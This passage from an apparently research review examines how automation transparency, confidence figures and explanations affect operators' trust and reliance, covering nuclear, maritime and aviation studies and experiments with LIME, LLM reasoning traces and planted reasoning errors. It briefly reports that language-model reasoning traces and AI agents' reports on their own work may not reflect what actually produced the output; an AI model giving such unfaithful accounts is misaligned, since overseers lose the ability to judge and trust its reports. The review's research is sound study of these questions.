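Workload may also explain part of the difference. The pilots also had to fly an aircraft, while the students only had to judge the recommendation. Wiczorek and Manzey found that alarms with several grades of likelihood helped people who were busy with a second task. Bartlett and McCarley had people use an aid to judge whether blue or orange dots were in the majority, with no second task, and found no benefit from graded certainty in any of the formats they tried. Graded labels may be more useful to people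 who have little time to check for themselves and need to decide when to do so.

### Statements about accuracy that change behaviour

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed that people respond strongly to a confidence figure. Forty-one students saw simulated radar images for one second each and had to say whether a target was present. An aid then reported 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that there was one, and these figures matched how often a target was actually present.

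With clear images, the students reported a target in about 77%, 52% and 34% of cases. They seem to have calibrated well, but their false alarm rate rose from 26% when the aid's confidence was 25% to 63% when it was 75%. Answering in line with the stated percentages did not help them identify which images contained a target.

Spain and Bliss also told some students that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores and others that it was obsolete, although it performed the same in both cases. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 75%, students reported a target in 20.3 of 24 cases if they had been told the aid was advanced and 17.8 if they had been told it was obsolete. A statement about accuracy can therefore change how much people rely on an aid whether or not it is true, at least when they can see little for themselves.

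An accurate warning can also have side effects. Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability*, had 271 naval aviation trainees supervise several uninhabited aircraft for 42 minutes with the help of three automated systems. Nobody told the trainees that the systems differed in reliability. Halfway through, an alert warned them that the least reliable system might falter. They then performed better with that system but worse with one of the others. Perhaps the warning drew their attention away from the other system or made them doubt it without good reason.

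### Trust and reliance respond to different things

Accuracy has the most dependable effect on trust. It raised trust in the experiments with the Recommender, the swarm and the robot, and raised final trust in both of Short's experiments. In Lehman's (2019) *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, participants in a simulated intelligence task could hand part of their work over to automation. They trusted the more reliable automation more, but did not hand over work more often or sooner. Many preferred to keep control even when this made them run out of time.

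Accuracy affects reliance less than it affects trust. A meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, cited by Short, found that greater reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised dependence. In Short's own data, participants followed the more accurate services only five to eight percentage points more often than the less accurate ones, although their accuracy differed by 20 points.

Stating an aid's accuracy mainly changes how readily people agree with it. They accept more of its advice when a label or description is favourable and less when it is not, which helps to the extent that the statement is true and should change the decision. The labels tested in 2024 shifted reliance from one mission to the next but had no overall effect on trust. Such labels are also dangerous when an aid lacks a crucial piece of information, because the aid may then be highly confident and wrong.

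Visible reasoning has a weaker and less consistent effect on trust than accuracy does. It raised trust in the swarm experiment and the 2024 experiment, and made no difference in Lehman's or the 2023 Recommender experiment. In the coffee factory experiment, it lowered trust when the automation was poor. Its effect on reliance depends on whether the operator can use the reasoning to judge the advice. Lehman's participants had a demanding main task and may have had no attention left for anything but the recommendation. The Recommender's users had training, simple charts and errors they could see, but even they gained mostly by accepting more good advice.

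## Studies with professional operators

The students in the vehicle experiments learned their task in a single session, whereas reactor operators and ships' officers have years of experience and may notice when a reason the automation gives makes no sense in their plant or waters. Professionals are therefore more likely to meet Jacovi and colleagues' condition for intrinsic trust, which is that the user already knows what sound reasoning looks like. But transparency could also be less useful to them, because they may be able to work out what the automation is doing without it.

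### What realism adds and what it costs

A full-scope simulator reproduces a whole control room and the behaviour of the plant. Crews have to read a display while handling alarms, following procedures and talking to one another, as they would at work.

Results from simpler tasks don't always hold in more complex ones. Laboratory studies had suggested that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies and did not find this pattern. In one of them, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on how people handled failures, on their awareness of the situation or on their workload. However, most participants in that study were engineers rather than licensed operators,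 and they worked alone.

Licensed operators are scarce, so these studies are small. Members of a crew also influence one another, so a crew of three provides one independent result rather than three. The table shows how large an effect has to be for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming that every participant or crew works with both displays and that the significance threshold is the usual 5%. Effects are given in standard deviations of the difference between a participant's two scores.

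| Participants or crews | Smallest effect the study can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 0.6 |
| 34 | 0.5 |
| 131 | 0.25 |

A study of six crews will usually miss all but very large effects. When it does detect an effect, it will tend to overestimate the size, because only the largest estimates reach statistical significance. Realistic scenarios make both problems worse, because differences between them add noise to the scores.

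One compromise is to develop a method with novices and then check the results with experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments on control-room tasks as part of an effort to develop methods for studying novices. It then ran a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator.

### Component automation and a procedure agent

Much of the automation in a nuclear plant consists of small devices that each handle one part of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning list five kinds. Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous in the current situation. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep values within their operating range, and protections keep them within safety limits. Automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

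Automated devices can confuse a crew when they act without its knowledge. For example, an operator may try to open a valve without knowing that an interlock is holding it shut.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators. In the first two, the researchers made all five kinds of device transparent in the control-room interface. Crews performed better, which appeared to confirm the long-standing advice to make automation visible.

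In the third experiment, an automated agent took control of the plant and carried out the steps of the operating procedures, while dedicated displays showed the crew what it was doing. The earlier benefits did not recur. Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that what works for components will also work for agents.

Supervising such an agent is very different from working alongside an interlock. In a 2009 experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning describe, automation brought a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half its full reactor power and did basic monitoring, while operators stepped in when systems failed. The operators had never worked with automation that actively ran the whole plant. The researchers varied the automation's transparency, but also staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty.

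Jamieson and Skraaning then searched the results for moments when operators had lost track of the plant, using performance scores, video, simulator logs and interviews. Of 144 cases, 17 looked like probable lapses. After experts had examined these 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the decline they had expected under high automation had not occurred. If crews can keep track of an automated plant without a more transparent display, such a display has less to improve.

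### Navigators and a ship that steers itself

Shipping companies may soon ask navigators to supervise autonomous ships, often from a control centre on shore. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes two roles for the navigator. A backup operator follows the navigational information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator waits until the system asks for help. The backup operator has to judge whether the ship's plan is sound, so the system's reasoning matters more in that role.

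*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 34 navigators viewed the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Four versions of the display revealed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. For example, a display of reasoning might show that the system had classified another ship as crossing from the right, which means that the system's own ship must give way under the collision rules.

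Greater transparency improved the navigators' awareness of the situation without increasing their mental workload. Heavier traffic reduced their awareness and increased their workload with every version of the display. The one exception was comprehension of the system's reasoning. Complex traffic normally made this harder, but transparency cancelled out the effect.

However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. The delay may be acceptable on the open sea, where a navigator often has minutes to act, but van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is short.

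The navigators' task was to interpret the system's plans, so the experiment does not provide hit rates or correct rejection rates like those from the student experiments. It does show that transparency helped professionals understand an agent, which they must do before they can reject a bad manoeuvre.

A second maritime study had less favourable results. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Seeing clearly what the ship will do may make operators less likely to intervene.

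### Army aviators and the question of overload

A US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), tested 24 qualified Army aviators who had flown an average of about 2,600 hours. It seems at first to provide the strongest evidence that transparency can overload professionals.

The aviators worked on a laboratory task battery rather than a flight simulator. The battery was a desktop program with four simplified tasks: switching off warning lights, setting radio frequencies after spoken instructions, keeping a drifting circle on a target, and pumping fuel between tanks. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) explain in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* that people who are not pilots can easily understand and perform these tasks. The battery gave these professionals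 little chance to use what they knew about flying.

An automated system could take over any of the four tasks. It used a model to estimate the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way, and acted when the estimate became too high or too low. With voluntary handoff, the system suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoff, the system made the change itself. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for acting on it, while the opaque display had only the switches. Every aviator completed a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations of handoff and display.

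Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display increased workload and made aviators worse at multitasking and at monitoring the lights. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoff as the default, with transparency available mainly in training or on request. However, most of their published averages do not support their conclusion. Higher is better in the first four rows of the table below. The multitasking and light-monitoring scores are shown without the reversal that Vogl and colleagues applied before their analysis.

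| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Light monitoring (out of 100) | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and light monitoring differed reliably between the two displays. Both averages were better with the transparent display, which contradicts Vogl and colleagues' account. They also say that projection, the ability to anticipate what will happen next, was better with the opaque display, but its average was better with the transparent one. Only the comprehension result matches their account.

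Either the averages or the conclusions must be wrong. A sign error may be the cause, since the analysis reversed some scores and then merged them into combined measures that have no natural direction. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study is poor evidence that transparency overloads aviators. The aviators rated their workload about the same with both displays.

The results for handoff are more consistent. Aviators who decided when to hand over a task scored better on comprehension and on the radio task. Part of the gain in comprehension may be an artefact, because one question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people are likely to remember switches they pressed themselves.

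Trust also depended on how tasks were handed to the automation, while the display had no statistically reliable effect. The evidence for the handoff's effect is mainly where the aviators looked. When the fuel task was automated, they spent less time watching it if they had chosen to hand it over, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as greater trust. But the automation was deliberately imperfect, designed to score about 80% on most tasks, so watching it less was not necessarily more appropriate.

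The clearest sign of overload among professionals comes from air traffic control. *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025) describes an experiment by Hurter and colleagues with three displays for an aid that resolves conflicts between aircraft. The first showed only the proposed solution. The second added a map of the routes the algorithm had explored and marked which were safe. The third previewed the solution step by step alongside the alternatives. Under high time pressure, controllers preferred little transparency.

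This is evidence about preference, and people sometimes prefer a display that isn't best for them. But it is consistent with the navigators' slower comprehension. In both cases the burden of a richer display was reading time, which a questionnaire about mental effort can fail to measure.

### What operators look for when automation fails

In a dissertation, Zou studied how people would supervise automated drone traffic near an airport, where drones must keep clear of crewed aircraft. Zou distinguishes operational transparency, which covers what the automation is doing, its goals and its effects on its surroundings, from engineering transparency, which covers how the algorithm works internally.

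In a survey, air traffic controllers and drone experts considered 20 possible display elements. They found operational information more useful when everything was working normally, but engineering information became more useful when the routing failed.

Zou then condensed the 20 elements into eight, each with its own button, and observed which ones operators used in a moving simulation. The most useful was the closest point of approach, which shows where a drone will come nearest to a crewed aircraft and how far apart they will be. When the routing failed, operators typically looked for more information, including changes in the constraints on the route and details of the algorithm's search. They used these to understand the failure and find a way around it. A picture of the search could show, for example, which areas were probably free of conflicts.

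This suggests that operators don't need the same amount of insight all the time. The closest point of approach is a good check on a route even for someone who knows nothing about the algorithm, and operators don't need to see the algorithm's inner workings until there is a problem to solve.

This arrangement is weak because operators must know when to ask for more information. Zou's interface displayed an orange message when the automation failed. A decision aid that gives wrong advice without detecting the error provides no such prompt, and the student experiments showed that many people don't open optional reasoning. Information that reveals errors the aid misses therefore needs to be on the screen from the start.

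### Why the procedure agent gained nothing

An agent's reasoning may be harder to display than the state of a component. An interlock is either blocking an action or not, and a trained operator already knows what it is for. A procedure agent has a current step, conditions to check, reasons for choosing one branch over another, and upcoming steps, all of which change as the plant changes.

Zou provides some support for this explanation. In a separate study of understanding, participants saw the workings of two kinds of route-finding algorithm, one that searches systematically through a network of positions and one that tries random points. The random kind's behaviour was harder to predict, but it seemed easier to understand because its general idea was intuitive. The kind of reasoning an algorithm uses can therefore affect how much people gain from seeing it. When an algorithm did something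 unexpected that the extra information didn't explain, participants could end up more confused than they would have been without the information.

The alternative explanation is that the displays for agents were worse, which is plausible given the inconsistencies that Skraaning and colleagues found in displays based on the SAT model. The procedure agent's separate displays also gave crews more to read, and the Army's transparent panel added to a busy screen. That panel explained why the system proposed to take over a task, but not how well the system would perform it.

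The navigator experiment shows that transparency can help professionals understand an agent. The display took long preparation. In the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe describes observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, then developing the design in workshops with five. The display's success supports the view that better displays would have helped the nuclear crews. But collision avoidance follows rules that every navigator knows, so its reasoning may be unusually easy to show. The result is evidence against the idea that agents in general cannot be made transparent, but some kinds of reasoning may still be much harder to display than others.

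Chance or unfamiliarity may also explain some of the split. A single experiment with few crews can easily miss a real benefit, and crews who have worked with interlocks for years may need time to learn what an agent's display means. Nobody has yet separated these possibilities. A direct test would use the same procedure agent and compare its dedicated displays with a design that shows each reason beside the pump or valve the agent is about to operate.

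## Experiments on explanations from machine-learning and language models

The Recommender's chart could show the whole calculation because it was short. It had three scores, their weights and a few adjustments for weather, and the reader could understand every number. A neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions combines millions of numbers, and almost none of them means anything on its own. Displaying them all would be complete but would not help the operator, so the operator of a learned model sees a substitute for the full calculation.

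Sometimes the substitute is a simpler model that imitates the original. LIME, a popular method of this kind, slightly alters the case, for example by deleting words from a product review, and records how the original model's output changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results, and the screen highlights the words with the most weight in that formula.

With language models, the substitute is usually prose. Given a question and an answer, a language model can write a justification, even if a different model produced the answer. Many also generate a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the final answer. Some companies show users the trace, and others show only a summary.

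### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model did to reach its output. Readers can't judge this from the text, because they can see only whether the reasons sound right. For example, a model might pick option A in a chemistry test because A was the most common right answer in its training data, and then write a sound chemical argument for A. Readers who check the chemistry will learn that A is right, but not that the model would have picked A even if it were wrong, so they can't foresee which questions it will get wrong.

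*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker definition, common in research on language models, under which the written reasoning must reliably support the output. The chemical argument meets this definition, although the model did not choose A for that reason.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite several studies in which reasoning traces did not reflect what had determined the answer. The same doubt applies to AI agents' reports on their own work. They also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones. Jacovi and colleagues' intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the system actually reasons. An unfaithful explanation can make users feel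 they understand this when they don't.

### A model that people could read

Some learned models are simple enough to show to users directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested such a model in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. One version used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used eight features. Some participants saw the multipliers, including $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the prediction. Every version made the same predictions, so only the presentation could cause differences between the groups.

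For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely could have made their estimates more accurate, because the model's estimates were better on average than theirs.

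The experimenters also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

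The multipliers were faithful because they were the model, and the screen showed the cause of the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment. Their later experiments support this. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they heard about any model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointed out which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared. Unlike the general reminder to check carefully, which had not helped users of the Recommender, this note told people which case to check.

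The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom without a note pointing it out. The experiments still show that a readable model, the kind Rudin recommends, is not enough to make people good at catching its errors.

### Explanations that raised agreement

By 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the AI would have done better alone. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. When the aid is so much better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, including an explanation that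 doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted phrases, chosen either by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers had adapted from a preparation book or written themselves.

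On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not raise accuracy further, and people who saw highlights for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong. They became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but these opposite effects don't show in the overall averages.

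Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its highlights did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of these errors were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who had watched the AI make obvious mistakes learned to discount it.

They also tried highlighting the evidence for each answer in a different colour. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to follow wrong advice but also less accurate when the advice was right. An adaptive version showed the evidence for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve, which would have required them to find better answers than the AI's.

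Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to predict strangers' income category with a model's help. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, the confidence scores aligned people's trust with the model's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Confidence scores without reasons don't show which answers are wrong. If an aid is 70% confident in each of ten answers and three are wrong, all ten carry the same score. The participants also had little knowledge to add, since Bansal and colleagues report accuracy on this task of 65% for people alone, 75% for the model and 73% for the two together.

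Rajabiyazdi's *Automation Transparency in a Machine Learning (ML)-based Decision Support System* reports an experiment closer to industrial work, using a simulated system that advised on when equipment needed maintenance. It found no evidence that showing the rationale for the advice improved reliance or performance, but with only 24 participants, it could have missed a moderate benefit.

Later work with language models has mostly repeated the finding about agreement. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included links to sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies, both of which give a reader something to check.

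### Telling people where a model is weak

If an explanation makes an aid more persuasive, a designer could have the aid disclose its weaknesses instead. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) did this with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They trained a decision tree to predict which of the model's answers were wrong. The tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, so the aid could report how often its predictions were right for "similar individuals".

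The experiment had 272 participants, who each judged 40 people. One group had no aid. The others saw the aid's advice, either alone or with one of three additions: a statement that the aid was right 80% of the time, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals.

People without the aid were right 78% of the time. Those given only the aid's advice were right 79% of the time, compared with 80% for those also shown its overall accuracy, 82.5% for those also shown its confidence, and 81.5% for those also shown its accuracy for similar individuals. Only the last two groups did reliably better than people with no aid, and they were more accurate than the aid by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

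Eight of the 40 recommendations were wrong. The researchers chose four whose case-by-case figures were appropriately low and four whose figures were misleadingly high. The table shows how often a typical participant, a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice cases right, would accept each kind of advice. The values come from Behzad and colleagues' regression coefficients.

| Added to the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted, figures low | Wrong advice accepted, figures high |
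|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Confidence in each case | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | 97% | 47% | 91% |

Stating the aid's overall accuracy made people somewhat more willing to accept its advice, whether right or wrong. Showing a figure for each case led them to reject more of the wrong advice that came with a low figure, but accept more of the wrong advice that came with a high one. These two effects nearly cancelled out, and Behzad and colleagues found no reliable change in how often people accepted wrong advice overall. In practice, the net effect would depend on how many of an aid's errors carry low figures.

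Behzad and colleagues suggest that information about the aid's strengths and weaknesses calibrated trust slightly better than information about its confidence, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable. A large difference would have been surprising, because the experiment in effect compared two kinds of confidence information. The tree could have shown why a case was risky, but participants saw only a percentage.

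In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 British participants rated a skin-cancer classifier's predictions on 15 photographs. Each photograph came with a score for how likely the lesion was to be malignant, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Before starting, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. The other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, both or neither.

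The kind of example made no difference to trust. The warning had a small effect on ratings of individual predictions compared with no examples, but the effect depended on how the researchers measured it. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate, and their ratings of the three correlated at 0.87 to 0.93.

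Ventura and colleagues conclude that the photographs people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of photographs, and the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Most of that difference may be an artefact of how the researchers measured calibration. They used the distance between a person's trust and the model's performance, and for most of their benchmarks that performance differed between sets, so the distance would vary even if everyone trusted the model equally. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

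No participant had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment does not show whether the warning would have changed anyone's decisions. The warning described the model as fragile in general but did not mark the photographs on which the model had failed.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the explanations that language models now give. To learn how explanations affect people who cannot work out the answer themselves, they gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem themselves.

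Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that makes its full reasoning trace available. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, on top of a fixed payment. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger pool.

There were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

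- the answer alone
- the answer with the full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, by another model
- the answer with an argument that it was correct
- the answer with arguments that it was correct and that it was incorrect

DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments in the last two conditions, but a different model had answered the questions, so the arguments could be faithful to that model's reasoning only by accident.

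The paper reports how often people accepted right answers and how often their judgments were correct overall. Because half the answers were wrong, overall accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, so

correct rejection rate = 2 × accuracy − hit rate

With the answer alone, this gives 2 × 53.8% − 60.9%, or 46.7%. The table shows the same calculation for the other conditions, along with d′ and c.

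| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgments | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

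(Another table in the paper differs by about a point in places. It puts the correct rejection rate at 46% both with the answer alone and with the trace.)

Palod and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that arguments both for and against an answer are the only kind of explanation that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. A purely persuasive explanation would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, but traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by at most 2. People who saw traces also made exactly as many correct judgments as people who saw both sides, and their d′ was slightly higher.

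The paper also says that two-sided arguments were the only condition in which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, but summaries did this too, by very little. It reports that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of the answers people judged correct that were wrong. But that share was highest, at 47%, for people who saw no explanation. It was 42% with traces, 44% with one-sided arguments for the answer and 41% with two-sided arguments.

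The two-sided arguments changed the direction of people's mistakes. They barely changed c, while the traces and one-sided arguments made people much more willing to agree. This difference matters when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does ten times as much harm, the total harm per 100 judgments is about 286 units with the answer alone, 288 with a trace and 251 with two-sided arguments. In that case, reading the trace would take an operator time without reducing harm.

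Even this conclusion is tentative, because each condition had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The difference between two correct rejection rates therefore has a standard error of about 7 points, and the 6-point gain from two-sided arguments could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that traces increased acceptance of right answers, since that increase is more than twice its standard error.

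The arguments against the answers were also weak. Palod and colleagues print one set for an integral that the model had solved correctly. It lists possible mistakes, such as mishandling a substitution or forgetting a factor of one half, but doesn't show that the answer contains any of them. A model can write such a list about any answer. Reading one may make people more cautious, but to know when caution is right, they need an objection that applies to the particular answer.

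People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the traces, even though the arguments came from a model that had played no part in reaching the answer. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful.

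### Errors in the written reasoning

Park and colleagues looked at whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning, whereas Palod's participants judged answers. Each of Park's 800 participants read one short moral scenario with a picture, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. Participants answered whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

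| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.2 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to notice, even though the question told people to look for errors. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but they can notice a missing step only if they know what should have been there. Users of the Recommender had the same difficulty with a missing storm symbol, but they had a map to compare with the chart. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common flaw. Some may have been harmless, since people often leave out steps they consider obvious.

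People who reported an error trusted the system much less (an average rating of 2.0) than those who missed it (3.1). The second rating is close to the one for sound reasoning. Readers therefore adjust their trust when they find a flaw, but they have trouble finding flaws.

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning with words such as "perhaps" or "clearly". Participants reported errors in 50% of cases with a hedged tone and 41% with a confident one, while trust stayed about the same. These percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so some of the drop may reflect a general reluctance to report errors rather than a failure to recognise them.

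The layout of the reasoning may also matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats on arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format. They inserted a single error into some of the reasoning traces and asked 50 people to find it.

| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on sound traces | Planted errors located |
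|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| The majority result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for locating errors, while plain steps were the best. Lim and colleagues infer that more structure can make reasoning look clearer without making it easier to verify.

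The difference in locating errors between plain steps and plans is large, but the false alarm rates are much less certain because each format had only about 25 error-free traces to judge. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% fit two false alarms in 26 and five in 24, so the difference between them may reflect the responses of three people. The comparison is also uneven because only two of the formats had planted errors in the general-knowledge problems.

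### Making an answer cheaper to check

These experiments make more sense if an explanation can change how likely the operator thinks the advice is to be right, or make the advice easier to check. On the second effect, Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argued that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify only when the effort is low enough.

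A simple inequality shows how the two jobs differ. Let r be the aid's accuracy, q the chance that a check exposes an error, L the cost of acting on wrong advice and k the cost of a check. If checking never leads the operator to reject good advice, it is worthwhile when

(1 − r) · q · L > k

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, a check exposes 80% of its errors, and each uncaught error takes ten minutes to repair. Checking then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 600 = 48 seconds of repair per recommendation, so a 20-second check is worthwhile but a two-minute check isn't. If an explanation shortens the check from two minutes to 20 seconds, a sensible operator who used to accept every recommendation will start checking them and catch most errors.

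By contrast, an explanation that merely sounds good raises the operator's estimate of r. This makes the left side look smaller, so the operator has less reason to check.

Suppose an aid states that 8,633 is not a prime number. If it highlights the digits that most influenced its answer, the operator still has to search for factors, but if it adds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, the operator can check the answer with one multiplication. This check works whether the aid found the factors by division, by guessing or from memory. An operator who only needs to know whether this answer is right can therefore use an unfaithful explanation, provided that it includes a way to check the answer. Faithfulness matters for other purposes, such as predicting which answers the aid will get wrong or finding out whether it used information that it should have ignored.

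The highlights in Bansal and colleagues' review task made it easier to agree with the AI but did little to make its answers easier to check. People still had to read a whole review to make sure that it was positive. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review that opens with praise and ends with criticism, where a reader could stop at the highlighted first sentence and miss the criticism.

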